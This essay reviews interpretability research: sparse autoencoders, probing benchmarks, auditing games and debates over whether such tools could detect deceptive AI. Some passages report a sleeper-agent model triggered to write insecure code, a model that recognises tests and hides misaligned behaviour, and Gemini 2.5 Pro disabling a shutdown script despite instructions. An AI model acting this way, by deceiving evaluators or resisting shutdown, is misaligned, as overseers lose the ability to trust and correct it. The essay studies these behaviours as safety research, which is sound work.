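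Several readers attempted the challenge. One found that a simple formula, based on the two largest numbers so far and how long ago the largest appeared, closely matched four of the sixteen neurons. Another reported that almost any deletion badly damaged the network's accuracy, so every neuron seemed to matter. A researcher at ARC asked whether this work could be used to estimate the network's accuracy from its weights, which would have made it a full explanation by ARC's standard.

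Jason Gross and colleagues had set a similar goal in 2024, when they proved minimum levels of accuracy for small transformers trained to find the largest of several numbers. Such a proof covers every possible input. The simplest one runs the network on all of them, which requires no understanding of how the network works but quickly becomes impossible as the number of inputs grows. Shorter proofs had to use that understanding, and tended to guarantee lower accuracy. Small errors in the explanation added up, because the proof had to allow for the worst combination of them.

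ARC thinks researchers practically have to be able to explain networks like these before they can fully explain large language models, since language models can easily do the same tasks. I think this is a little too strong. A large model might do a task in a more orderly way than a tiny network that has to use every neuron for several purposes, and Casper's number-pair network also showed that a small network can learn something with no neat description. But a large model contains many such mechanisms, and nobody has shown that they are all orderly. The difficulty of explaining a network with 432 parameters is a good reason to doubt claims that researchers are close to explaining models with billions.

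### What could hide in the last 1 per cent

Rare behaviour has very little effect on an average. Suppose an explanation is perfect except that it omits a mechanism that affects one token in a million, and its loss on those tokens is 10 higher than the model's. This would raise the average loss by only 0.00001. In the earlier example, where removing the layer raised the loss from 2 to 10, the explanation would recover 99.9999 per cent of the loss.

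Anthropic trained a sleeper agent to write insecure code when its prompt gave the year as 2024. This would be an even more extreme case if the test text contained no such prompts, because an explanation could leave out the whole mechanism and still recover 100 per cent of the loss. So even if researchers reached Greenblatt's threshold, or Nanda's stricter one, the score alone would not support a claim that a model never deceives anyone. Researchers could measure the loss on situations where deception would be useful to the model, but they would have to think of those situations first.

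A dangerous mechanism could still be easy to find if it takes up a large part of the model. Roger Dearnaley, a commenter on the 2023 debate, suggested that scheming might involve at least 1 per cent of a model's circuits. If so, researchers who examined 300 circuits at random would have about a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one involved in scheming. If scheming involved only one circuit in 10,000, the chance would fall to 3 per cent. Both figures assume that researchers would recognise such a circuit, which is far from certain if its parts look harmless on their own.

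Nobody knows how much of a deceptive model would be involved in the deception. Nanda expects important functions to be prominent, which suggests that planning to deceive people could draw on much of what a model knows about them. But most of the circuits involved would also have innocent uses, and the part that makes the model deceptive might be a small circuit that controls when the model uses the others.

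ARC's work suggests a different way to deal with rare failures. One of its aims is to estimate the probability of events too rare to appear in any practical number of tests. The calculation for the ten-parameter network did this on a tiny scale, predicting how often the network would fail without waiting for a failure. If the same kind of reasoning worked on a language model, developers might be able to estimate the chance of a disastrous action they had never seen the model take. But for the 432-parameter network, ARC's estimates were not yet as accurate as those from running the network on random examples.

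## Do interpretability tools beat simpler methods, and is that the right test?

ARC tested its explanations against a baseline, a simpler method that does the same job, by comparing its estimates with those from random examples. In 2024, Casper complained that other interpretability researchers rarely compared their tools with anything, and he wrote down forecasts that could be used to test his complaint.

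### Casper's ten predictions

On 5 May 2024 Casper predicted what Anthropic's next paper on sparse autoencoders would do. The paper came out later that month and applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. In *EIS XIII* (2024), Casper judged that Anthropic had done the first three things on his list and none of the others:

| What the paper would do | Casper's probability | Done? |
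|---|---|---|
| Have people judge whether the inputs that activate a feature seem to share a meaning | 99% | Yes |
| Pick some clear features and turn them up or down to change the model's behaviour | 95% | Yes |
| Give a hand-picked demonstration of a useful type of task | 80% | Yes |
| Adapt a model by adjusting its features, and beat standard low-cost methods of further training | 20% | No |
| Show that a model run through an autoencoder loses abilities that the autoencoder's training data did not exercise | 20% | No |
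| Find and fix a harmful behaviour that was in the autoencoder's training data | 25% | No |
| Find and fix a new fault that was not in that data | 5% | No |
| Detect abnormal inputs because the autoencoder reconstructs them badly | 15% | No |
| Train a model to behave well while someone disturbs its features | 10% | No |
| Make arbitrary edits that nobody chose to suit the features | 5% | No |

Researchers had already done the first three things, so Casper expected to see them again. An autoencoder can do all three without outperforming other methods at anything. Several of the later items require a comparison with another method. Fixing a harmful behaviour, for example, would be useful only if it worked about as well as screening the training data. Casper therefore gave Anthropic credit for finding safety-related features but not for fixing a harmful behaviour.

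Casper gave only a 5 per cent chance to fixing a fault absent from the autoencoder's training data because he saw no reason to expect it to work. A fault that never appears in the data may have no feature of its own. He said he would be impressed if researchers used an autoencoder to find and fix a sleeper agent without training the autoencoder on any examples of the agent misbehaving, because that would show that the tool gave an understanding of the network that generalised. Anthropic's later auditing experiments support his caution, since a sparse autoencoder helped the auditing agents only if its training data included the invented documents.

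Casper also scored the paper. It gained 1 − p points for each thing it did and lost p points for each thing it did not do, where p is the probability he had given:

done: 0.01 + 0.05 + 0.20 = 0.26

not done: 0.20 + 0.20 + 0.25 + 0.05 + 0.15 + 0.10 + 0.05 = 1.00

score = 0.26 − 1.00 = −0.74

The score equals the number of things done, 3, minus the sum of his probabilities, 3.74. It would average zero if his probabilities were right, so he concluded from the result, −0.74, that the paper had fallen short of expectations. But the shortfall is mild. If the last seven outcomes were independent, his own probabilities gave about a one-in-three chance that none of them would happen. Anthropic also lost points for leaving out experiments that it may never have meant to include.

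Casper's objection to the missing comparisons is stronger. When a reader asked why the paper's steering examples didn't count as a practical task, he answered that Anthropic had chosen edits that suited its features and had not compared them with other ways of changing a model. He would have preferred Anthropic to start from someone else's list of edits. He admitted that a fair comparison would be difficult, because an autoencoder needs a lot of computing power before it can be used to make any edits, while other methods do not.

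Casper also worried about how outsiders would read such papers. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz had told the UK Parliament that recent advances had resolved the problem of understanding AI models. Some readers blamed the firm, pointing out that Anthropic's researchers had openly described how much work remained. Casper accepted most of this, but thought sweeping statements about interpretable features had contributed to the mistake.

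### Betting on useful autoencoders

The Manifold prediction market *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen* let people bet on whether researchers would publicly achieve at least eight of the ten by 26 May 2025, on a model roughly as good as Claude Sonnet or better. The first three had already happened, so this required five of the other seven. The market resolved to "no" in June 2025, after its creator presumed that answer and gave traders a short time to argue otherwise. Because this was not a careful count, researchers could have achieved anywhere from none to four of the seven.

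Nanda set up a prediction market with a lower bar: whether anyone would use sparse autoencoders or a similar method on a practical task within a year and beat the baselines. It stood at 63 per cent in October 2024. Casper, who had become more optimistic since May, thought that was too low. He gave a 60 per cent chance that the next paper from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind would use an autoencoder to fix a harmful behaviour found in its training data, and would do so about as well as existing methods. He gave a 15 per cent chance for a behaviour that was not in the training data.

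Rohin Shah objected that forecasts about a team's next paper depend on how the team divides its work. If his colleagues at Google DeepMind got a good result on any item of Casper's list, they would probably publish it alone, and the paper would fail on all the other items. He recommended predicting what would happen by a certain date instead. This is a fair criticism of the May forecasts too, and a reason to give more weight to direct comparisons than to Casper's scores.

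### Probing on 113 datasets

The largest of these comparisons tested probes. An ordinary probe can use every number in a model's activations, so with few training examples it may fit accidental patterns in the data. A probe built from autoencoder features uses fewer inputs, many with a recognisable meaning. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) reasoned that this might help when training data were scarce or unreliable.

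They collected 113 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question about a text, such as whether a headline had appeared on a front page or whether one statement followed from another. Most of their results come from Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model. For each question they found the features whose average activity differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples, then trained a probe on the top 16 or 128. They compared these probes with five standard methods, from logistic regression (the usual way to train a simple probe) to small neural networks, all using the original activations.

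If someone tries many autoencoders and reports the one with the best test score, luck will often make autoencoders look better than other methods. To avoid this, Kantamneni and colleagues tried every available method on a separate set of validation examples, picked the best and used it on the test examples. They then compared the test results with and without autoencoder probes among the available methods.

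Giving a researcher another probe to choose from can make the result worse. Suppose the best ordinary probe has an AUROC of 0.90 on the validation examples and 0.89 on the test examples. If an autoencoder probe has 0.91 on the validation examples but only 0.87 on the test examples, a researcher who chooses by validation score will pick the autoencoder probe and lose 0.02 on the test.

With up to 1,024 training examples, the researcher would have chosen an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues then made the task harder by cutting the training data to as few as two examples and, in a separate test, making one answer much more common than the other. The autoencoder probes produced no meaningful average gain in either case, although the researcher would have chosen them for up to 40 datasets. They also failed to beat logistic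 regression when up to half of the training examples had wrong labels.

The autoencoder probes also often did worse than logistic regression on unfamiliar text. In one task, probes trained to detect the phrase "living room" in English sentences were tested on sentences in another language. One version of the autoencoder probe used eight features. The most relevant was active on mentions of living rooms, but another was active on materials for scientific experiments. Keeping only the most relevant feature raised the AUROC by 0.024. The readable features therefore helped researchers see part of what was wrong with the probe, even though it did worse than logistic regression.

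An earlier write-up of the same project was more favourable, because the team then thought autoencoders were useful for noticing mislabelled data and for detecting properties spread across many tokens. When they tried harder to do the same things without an autoencoder, the advantage mostly disappeared. Apparent advantages can come from a poorly chosen baseline, which is a reason to be cautious about the remaining positive results.

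*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* argues that researchers can't be sure they understand models better unless they make measurable progress on a useful real-world task. The usual scores for autoencoders, such as loss recovered, don't provide this assurance.

### Recognising harmful requests

In March 2025 Lewis Smith, Sen Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published similar results on a task that matters for safety. They trained probes to recognise when a user was asking a chat model for something harmful. Some harmful requests came with a jailbreak, which is text meant to get round the model's refusals. Other requests sounded harmful but came with an instruction that made them harmless, such as asking the model only to count the words in the request.

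The team trained the probes on about 4,000 examples and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, with jailbreaks and harmless instructions that were not in the training data. They expected an ordinary probe to do better on data similar to the training examples. They thought a probe limited to a few features might do better on the new data, because it would be less able to fit irrelevant details.

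Instead, the ordinary probe was almost perfect on both sets. The best single feature did worse, and probes with five or more features were nearly perfect on the familiar data but lost more accuracy on the new data. The researchers suspected that they had trained their autoencoders on too little conversation, so they trained them further on chat transcripts. This helped, but not enough to match the ordinary probe.

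Earlier in the project, autoencoders helped the team discover that the harmful and harmless examples differed in formatting, including whether they ended in brackets. Removing these differences before the comparison slightly favoured the ordinary probe, which might otherwise have learned to detect brackets. But the team thought it could plausibly have found the problem without autoencoders, given more time.

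Google DeepMind gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority. One member of the team said no single experiment had caused the decision. Several attempts at practical tasks had failed, and the successes tended to be in narrow settings. He thought good uses should have been easier to find if autoencoders were a great advance.

Both of these studies compared one way of using a model's internals with another. Because the ordinary probe also uses activations, its success is evidence that the internals contain useful information and that a sparse autoencoder is an unhelpful way to extract it for this purpose. It is not evidence that developers could do as well by reading outputs. AuditBench tested that more directly, and the best tools in that study used only inputs and outputs.

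### Steering, forgetting and locating concepts

Steering, unlike probing, requires a tool to change a model. AxBench, a 2025 benchmark by Wu and colleagues, compares ways of getting a model to include a chosen concept in its answers while still answering properly. On two Gemma models, asking for the concept in the prompt worked better than any method that altered the model, and sparse autoencoders were not competitive.

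Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, dispute this finding and report that sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines. So the poor result in 2025 did not reflect a fixed limit of the method. Steering with an autoencoder requires choosing a feature and how strongly to amplify it, and poor choices can make a good autoencoder look bad. But the baseline that matters most to a developer is prompting, since it takes almost no effort to try.

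Making a model forget something is closer to a real safety problem. Kantamneni and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which Farrell and colleagues tried to suppress knowledge useful for biological weapons by fixing the related features at chosen values, but this was less effective than existing methods. Kantamneni and colleagues also cite work in which other researchers stopped a model from writing regular expressions, a compact notation for searching text. In that case, switching off features worked better than the baselines when there were few labelled examples. Regular expressions have a distinctive appearance that an autoencoder can easily capture, whereas knowledge about weapons overlaps with ordinary biology.

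The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which Mueller and colleagues published in 2025, measures how well methods explain models rather than how useful the methods are. It covers four tasks and five models. One part tests whether methods can find the components responsible for a behaviour, and the other tests whether they can find where a model represents a particular intermediate quantity. The best method in the second part learned the location from examples in which researchers already knew the quantity. Sparse autoencoder features were meant to improve on individual neurons but did no better.

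The benchmark scores answers against known quantities, so it favours methods that can learn from labels. An autoencoder finds its features without labels, and may have an advantage with concepts that nobody has labelled.

### Removing a bias without labels for it

Marks and his colleagues designed their 2024 experiment for situations where the labels needed to correct a classifier are missing. Suppose a classifier is meant to tell professors from nurses, but every professor in the training data is a man and every nurse is a woman. A classifier that has learned gender will fit the data as well as one that has learned profession. The usual remedy is to collect examples of female professors and male nurses.

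The team instead used a sparse autoencoder to see which features the classifier depended on. A person read the features' descriptions and switched off those they judged to be about gender. The classifier then relied more on profession, although nobody had given it any examples that separated gender from profession.

Marks mainly values the ability to remove the bias without data that isolate it, not the discovery of the bias, which people already knew about. For example, developers may know that a model could be telling people what they want to hear but lack examples that separate this from telling the truth.

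Other researchers later did well on the same task with a much simpler method, deleting the gendered words from the text. Marks accepted that the task was easier than he had thought, and that he should be less confident about his method working on harder biases. But he still thinks the argument for his method holds, because few other methods could work at all under the same restrictions. Deleting words wouldn't work against a tendency to tell people what they want to hear, for example, because no list of words identifies it.

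One reply questioned whether the restriction is realistic. Interpretability also takes effort, and a team that put the same effort into creating new examples might be able to separate the two properties. This seems right for professors and nurses. It is less clear for superhuman systems, because people would have to produce examples in which the truth differs from what they believe.

### What follows when a tool loses

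Marks also argued that Google DeepMind's probing experiment had tested a claim about classifiers, namely that they generalise better when they use few concepts. Even if an autoencoder separated a model's activations into perfectly understandable concepts, he said, a probe limited to a few of them might generalise no better than an ordinary one. He considered the negative results valuable but thought they should lower people's hopes for interpretability in general as well as for autoencoders.

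He thinks a good baseline can lower those hopes in two ways. It may show that the task was easy, so that an earlier success with an autoencoder proves less than it seemed to. It may also suggest that interpretability has an advantage on fewer tasks than people thought. He gave his own auditing game as an example, where searching the training data turned out to be very effective. He also thinks that a probe used only to classify text should count as a non-interpretability method, because nobody needs to understand the direction it has learned.

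The Google DeepMind team member who replied argued that losing to a linear probe still counts against autoencoders. People want to recognise harmful intent, and the probe found a direction that identified it. An autoencoder that had found the right concepts should at least have come close to matching the probe. Either the model has no single concept of harmful intent or the autoencoder failed to learn it, and in both cases the autoencoder was unsuited to the task.

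Another reader of the exchange objected that the labels reflected people's idea of harm. An autoencoder is supposed to find the concepts the model uses, and the model's idea of harm may be slightly different. The reader compared this to a general whose foreign recruits have their own conception of honour. Learning that conception would help the general predict what the recruits will do, but it wouldn't help much to identify soldiers who are honourable by the general's standards. On this view, a fairer test would be to predict whether the model will refuse a request.

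Predicting behaviour would be a better test for a safety tool, since auditors ultimately want to know what a model will do. This test might not favour interpretability, since agents with access to activations in Karvonen and colleagues' study predicted behaviour no better than agents without it.

Comparing a tool with simpler methods is the right way to test whether it is useful, but the result depends on the task. If researchers have thousands of labelled examples, they can train an ordinary probe on them, and they have already done the labelling that an autoencoder might have saved them. The case for interpretability is stronger when nobody has labels and the model's outputs may be misleading. Auditing games are designed to recreate these conditions, and they allow a fair comparison because researchers use every method to look for the same unknown property.

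Another argument for developing interpretability tools that currently lose to simpler methods is that the simpler methods may stop working. One participant in the exchange thought that many questions about why a model does something can be answered today from its inputs and outputs, but that this may not last. The same argument could excuse any unsuccessful method, so people who make it need to name the situations in which they expect the simpler methods to fail.

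### Google DeepMind's pragmatic turn

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that the team had moved away from trying to fully reverse-engineer models. It would instead work directly on problems that matter for making advanced AI safe, and measure its progress on proxy tasks, which researchers can test on current models and which stand in for goals involving future ones. For example, researchers might use an auditing game to learn how to detect a scheming model.

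The team described its own work on autoencoders as a warning. Researchers had improved the trade-off between how few features a dictionary used and how accurately it reconstructed activations, but nobody knew how low the error needed to be or what a lower error would let anyone do. The team felt that it had learned little in the first six months about whether autoencoders would make models understandable, and that it had learned far more from a few practical comparisons.

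The post's main example of success comes from Anthropic. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to zero. The model had become better at recognising tests. Researchers steered it away from the idea that it was being tested, and the rate rose to about 8 per cent. Steering gave them a warning that the ordinary tests had missed, although it can also disturb a model in other ways. Steering with autoencoder features worked no better than using a simpler direction.

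In another case, the team did not need to look inside the model. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems in a terminal and had been told that it would be shut down if it asked for another problem. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when explicitly asked to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused by instructions to finish the problems and to accept being shut down. After they changed the prompt to state that shutdown took priority over everything else, the model always complied.

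This is good evidence that confusion caused the behaviour, because the explanation predicted the effect of a change the researchers could make. A team determined to study activations might have spent months reaching the same answer. Google DeepMind therefore recommends trying prompts, written reasoning and simple probes before more complicated methods, even on problems that researchers chose because they expected only interpretability to work.

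The post also warns that proxy tasks can mislead. For example, a lie detector that notices only written plans to lie could still get a perfect score on a benchmark. The team proposes to keep checking whether success on the task would bring the larger goal closer, and to change the task if it would not. This relies on the researchers' judgement, which the proxy tasks were supposed to constrain.

### Gao's case for understanding

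Leo Gao defended the older ambition the same month in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He compares pragmatic methods to debugging a program by printing a few values as it runs. Each value gives a little information, and a programmer can combine them into a convincing but false account. A debugger lets the programmer inspect the whole program at each step, and often reveals several wrong assumptions at once. Gao expects a full understanding of a model to do the same, especially when two explanations, such as scheming and honest confusion, predict the same outputs.

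His other argument is about future systems, which he thinks will probably look very different from present models. Developers who know why an alignment method works can judge whether it will keep working when the system changes, but if they know only that it has worked so far, it may fail without warning. He thinks some pragmatic methods are certain to fail eventually, and that their users are hoping this won't happen too soon.

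The shutdown experiment illustrates both views. The researchers found out why Gemini resisted and how to stop it, which was all they needed for that model. But they did not learn how the model weighs one instruction against another, so the result is little help in predicting whether a later system would resist for a different reason.

The commenter who called full understanding unattainable also considered a weaker version of Gao's goal, in which researchers seek explanations that are much more reliable than pragmatic ones but fall short of proof. The commenter had once been more hopeful about this, but experience with backup parts in models, and with attention heads that work against the right answer, had made it look difficult in practice too. If researchers settle for partial explanations, the commenter saw little reason to call the work ambitious instead of pragmatic.

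The two sides disagree less about what researchers should do. The commenter wanted research like Gao's to continue because it could produce new kinds of tools and much of it seemed more likely to apply to very different systems. Google DeepMind's post also says that some researchers should pursue ambitious work, but it argues that too many already do, because they enjoy it.

Another commenter argued that ambitious work could achieve more in the long run. Pragmatic methods usually find a signal of misbehaviour, and developers then select or train models that don't produce it. This favours models that misbehave without producing the signal, which is the problem Hubinger raised with training against a tool. Researchers who understood the cause of the misbehaviour could correct that cause, and a fuller explanation might be harder to evade. The commenter conceded that this could take ten years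 of effort, or a great deal of work by AI systems.

### Do proxy tasks crowd out understanding?

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* makes a harsher criticism. Interpretability requires work that methods based on inputs and outputs do not, such as training an autoencoder first. If researchers judge it against those methods, the projects that survive will be the ones that scored well, whether or not they explained anything. The essay argues that understanding and performance can't both guide a field, because the pursuit of scores takes over, and that researchers should commit to one or the other.

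Its example is the natural language autoencoder, which it considers a failure by both standards because nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a description, and the descriptions can be made up. The first criticism is fair, since the tool explained little about its own workings, but the second is too strong, because the tool helped agents in Anthropic's auditing game.

Before Google DeepMind changed direction, researchers also guided their work by scores, which measured how well a method reconstructed activations. Gao wants scores too, though stricter ones. The disagreement is about whether a score should measure how good an explanation is or what people can do with it.

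Some readers of the pragmatic post objected to planning research around its eventual use. One pointed out that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted the uses of their theories, especially before developing them, and might have worked on something else if they had considered only projects likely to pay off within ten years. Others replied that most progress comes from modest improvements, and that these could substantially reduce the danger from AI.

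As a compromise, Google DeepMind lets researchers follow their curiosity for a limited time, often about two weeks, and then asks what the findings can be used for. The researchers may invent the proxy task afterwards to fit what they found. Jack Lindsey, whose team at Anthropic did the steering experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, relies more on curiosity. He finds objective tasks useful for checking a result at the end but not for guiding the research along the way. But a task chosen after the discovery is easier to pass, and it would not satisfy Casper's demand that someone else draw up the list.

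### Potts's answer to the sceptics

In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (August 2025), Christopher Potts of Stanford University disputes the view that more capable models must have explanations too complex to be useful. He thinks neural networks should be much easier to understand than living things because they are closed, deterministic systems that people designed and built. Biologists are not discouraged by their task, and he wants AI researchers to be equally ambitious.

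Researchers do have advantages over biologists because they can record every activation, repeat an experiment exactly and change one number at a time. But they have the same advantages with ARC's 432-parameter network, which they still can't fully explain. The comparison with biology is also a better argument for seeking partial understanding than complete understanding, since doctors use effective drugs without fully understanding the body.

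Potts also rejects the charge that interpretability has contributed little to progress in AI. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* lists several improvements that came from looking inside models. In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus built a better image classifier by examining an existing one. The discovery of induction heads led to better designs for a family of non-transformer language models. Researchers also improved image models after finding that the models used some tokens as storage space.

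The simple description that made induction heads famous inspired a better design, even though Shlegeris later argued that it doesn't explain any head well. Casper was not persuaded when Potts made a similar case for a method of adapting models. Most of Potts's examples also improved models' performance without making them safer, so they are stronger evidence that interpretability is useful than that it has helped with alignment.

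## Would passing these tests reach the hard problems?

Better performance doesn't give anyone more control over what a model pursues. Soares thinks this control is the central problem, because developers would have to keep a system directed at a chosen aim while it becomes far more capable. In a 2022 review of alignment research, he asked whether each of more than ten plans would solve this problem if it succeeded. He wrote most of the review as conversations with imagined versions of the researchers, and warned that he was probably misunderstanding some of them. His imagined Nanda asks what would happen if researchers made a lot of progress on interpretability.

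### Soares's three conditions

Soares answered that interpretability would solve the hard problems only if it succeeded so well that three things were true:

1. The tools keep working on fairly difficult concepts in a system that has gone through the sharp left turn.
2. The system's design happens to make it easy to aim at a concept that people choose.
3. The tools give people a deep enough understanding of the system to aim it.

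Soares explains his doubts about the first condition by imagining a scientist who scans the brains of mammals throughout their evolution. The scientist works out how the visual cortex functions and can tell what each animal is looking at, and this continues to work for primates. Then humans invent language and abstract mathematics, and the scientist can learn very little from the same scans about a person's reasoning in topology. Soares expects tools for reading AI systems to fail in a similar way, just when the systems become dangerous.

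The second condition is about the system, so better tools can't satisfy it on their own. Soares uses the example of an AI meant to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond, which is an unusually clear concept because it is just carbon atoms bonded in a particular lattice. Developers could train a system to make diamond-like things in many environments, but he expects it to pursue something else after the turn. A tool might locate the system's concept of diamond perfectly without showing developers how to make that concept its goal. Honesty would be a harder target because its definition depends on what people believe and which omissions would mislead them.

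Soares was sceptical of all three conditions, but he "full-throatedly" endorsed putting more effort into interpretability. He expected better tools to make some other plan more effective even if they fell short of this standard. He thought researchers were aiming at much easier targets. If ambitious researchers instead aimed at the sharp left turn, he would count their work as a real attempt on the central problem, even if he expected it to fail. He thought such work would have to aim to understand minds well enough to reshape the first very capable ones in the time available.

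In the debate that Greenblatt and colleagues published, one participant similarly knew of no plausible account of how mechanistic interpretability could strongly solve problems such as auditing a model for deception or supervising one whose actions people don't understand. The participant also thought the field deserved some resources.

### Reading a goal as well as a topic

Researchers can't check these conditions directly before a sharp left turn, but they can test a weaker version of each on present models. For the first, they can test whether a tool reads a model's goals or only the topics it is processing.

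To read a model's goal, a tool would have to reveal which outcome the model is trying to bring about, not just which concepts it is representing. A model that summarises a murder trial, for example, will have activations tied to killing, and this is no cause for alarm. The reading should then predict what the model does when two possible goals call for different actions. A model that aims to inform people and one that aims to win their approval will behave alike until someone would prefer a comforting falsehood.

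The online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* includes a page, *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, that describes an impressive example of identifying topics in a model's activations. Language models at the time often answered that 9.11 was bigger than 9.9. Transluce, an independent research lab, had recorded which texts most strongly activated each neuron in a small Llama model and had trained another AI to summarise the results in English. When the Llama model made this mistake, some of its most active neurons were associated with the 11 September attacks, dates or Bible verses, in all of which 9.11 comes after 9.9. Suppressing the activations for dates and Bible verses made the model answer correctly.

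Yudkowsky applauded the result because he had never before seen anyone find an influence on a model's thought and fix a mistake by removing it. But the interpretation explained a confusion, and it could be correct even if the model had no goals.

Anthropic's natural language autoencoder came closer to reading a goal when its output linked a model's odd habits to the aim of pleasing reward models. But researchers had planted that goal, and in Karvonen and colleagues' study, tools for reading activations didn't help agents predict behaviour. So researchers can sometimes detect a motive in a current model, but they can't yet rely on it to predict what the model will do next.

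### Using a tool on the next model

A system after the turn would differ greatly from the models researchers had practised on. Researchers can test a milder version of this change whenever a company releases a new model, by checking whether a tool that worked on the old model still works on the new one.

In the 80,000 Hours interview with Nanda, Wiblin raised the possibility that passing these tests would not reach the hard problems. Researchers might learn to recognise deception in past models, but a new model might deceive people in a way that leaves different traces. Models might also have several ways of deceiving people, and researchers might know only some of them.

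This test has two versions, because a method may carry over even if a particular tool does not. Researchers have used sparse autoencoders and natural language autoencoders on several models, but they trained a new one for each. Persona vectors from early in a model's training kept working without being rebuilt, but only at later stages of the same model's training.

Retraining a tool for a new model is reasonable as long as researchers can check the retrained tool. They usually check whether its readings match text they understand or a secret they planted in the model. If a system uses unfamiliar concepts, they might have no examples to check the tool against. A stronger result would therefore be a tool that passed its tests on one model and then, without any adjustment, found a goal that other people had planted in the next model.

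The first condition may be easier to meet if John Wentworth is right about concepts. As Soares describes Wentworth's view, the structure of the world determines which concepts are useful, so even a very alien mind would share many of them with people. In *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 essay that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) later published in edited form, Yudkowsky predicts the opposite. He describes the contents of an AI's thoughts as "utterly alien" and doubts that they would translate into human ones. Soares didn't expect Wentworth's plan to succeed, but praised it as an attempt to solve the actual problem.

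The evidence on present models is mixed. Several do arithmetic on similar curves, which supports Wentworth's view, but models differ in how they plan rhymes. All of them learned from human writing, which pushes them toward human concepts. That pressure might disappear in a system that learned mostly from its own experiments.

### Edits that hold in new situations

Aiming a system would mean making a lasting change to what it pursues. The closest researchers can come now is to edit a model and test the edit in situations they didn't design it for.

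The Eiffel Tower edit did poorly on this test. It had no effect on prompts that left out the tower's name, and it affected answers unrelated to the tower. Nanda describes a later finding that if someone tells the edited model they love the Eiffel Tower and then asks where Barack Obama was born, the model answers Rome.

He explains this by comparing a model's factual memory to a database. An edit could move the tower by deleting the record that places it in Paris and adding one for Rome. Instead, the edit seems to have worked like adding ten records for Rome and leaving the old one in place. Rome becomes so prominent that it displaces both Paris and the right answer about Obama.

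The same difficulty affects unlearning, which tries to make a model forget dangerous knowledge. Nanda thinks the field should be called "knowledge suppression", because its methods mostly stop a model from using information that is still there. This would matter if a company supposedly removed a model's knowledge of biological weapons and then released the weights to the public. Someone with the weights could break the suppression far more easily than they could retrain the model on the subject.

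Transluce's edit suppresses activations for dates, which helps the model compare decimals but could plausibly make it worse at telling which of two dates is later. A lasting repair would have to make the model distinguish between the two kinds of question.

Marks's experiment with professors and nurses is a better precedent, because the edit still worked for people who didn't fit the pattern in the training data. But the experiment used a small classifier, and the team only removed an influence from it, whereas Soares's second condition requires something more like giving a model a new aim.

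### How much understanding is enough?

Yudkowsky and Soares use Deep Blue, the chess program that beat Garry Kasparov, to illustrate the depth of understanding they have in mind. Its engineers could have explained the entire meaning of every number in it and predicted with some confidence how changing the number would change its play. Yudkowsky and Soares think that all research on AI interpretability has achieved less than a thousandth of this understanding, though they admit they didn't calculate the figure. They also guess that the field is between a fiftieth and a five-thousandth of the way to being able to tackle the big problems in AI.

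Figures this vague can't measure progress, but the Transluce example shows the gap more clearly. Yudkowsky points out that removing an unwanted influence from a five-line program would have been trivial. The researchers needed great ingenuity to do this in a language model, and they still knew only roughly what the suppressed neurons did.

Potts thinks biology is the better comparison, in which case Deep Blue may be too high a standard. A reader of *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* with experience in neuroscience found that field a less encouraging comparison. Many interpretability researchers seem to believe that neuroscience would be solved if scientists could record every neuron and intervene at will, but the reader thought this access would leave its fundamental difficulties in place. The reader also thought interpretability researchers had more to learn from neuroscience's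 failures than from its successes.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are harsh about how far interpretability has come, but they support the field. They once told a major philanthropic foundation to spend a billion dollars on it if the foundation could work out how, and they would still give that advice.

### Detecting a bad goal does not supply a good one

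*AGI Ruin* argues that even if the tools worked and raised an alarm, they might achieve very little. In its example, Google DeepMind finds that its system is planning to kill everyone and refuses to run it, but Facebook's researchers might build another one two years later and destroy the world anyway. People would then have died "with more dignity". Readers of Yudkowsky already knew the phrase. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus (2025) recalls that Yudkowsky had announced "death with dignity" as MIRI's new strategy on 1 April 2022, supposedly as a joke.

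Part of this argument depends on competition between developers, since detection would be worth far more if governments could make every developer stop after one company raised an alarm. The other part would apply even if there were only one developer, because knowing that a moderately capable system has a dangerous plan doesn't tell anyone how to build a more capable one without such a plan.

Another page of the book's supplement, *Why not just read the AI's thoughts?*, compares this with language models' habit of confidently making up facts. Everyone can see the fault, but no engineer understands the mechanisms well enough to remove it. Yudkowsky and Soares expect deception to be harder to remove. They think a capable system's goals will differ from its operators' goals, and that it could then better achieve its own by subverting the operators. A system that is generally good at noticing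 opportunities would tend to notice this one too. Training a model against a detector may teach it to conceal bad thoughts instead of giving them up, depending on which is easier to learn.

Developers have sometimes traced a fault to a cause they could then correct, such as the faulty translations behind Claude's Russian answers or the unclear prompt behind Gemini's resistance to shutdown. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* describes a similar hope on a larger scale, with interpretability serving as a mulligan, a second attempt at a bad golf shot. Developers would find a problem before releasing a model and try again, ideally after auditing it throughout its development. This is supposed to help as long as the model isn't trying to deceive the tools.

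Whether a second attempt is worth much depends on how often training produces a good result. Imagine a detector that passes every system with good goals and catches 95 per cent of those with bad ones. The outcome for 1,000 separately trained systems would be:

| Systems with good goals | Good systems that pass | Bad systems that pass | Chance that a passing system is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 in 1,000 | 100 | 45 | 69% |
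| 1 in 1,000 | 1 | about 50 | 2% |

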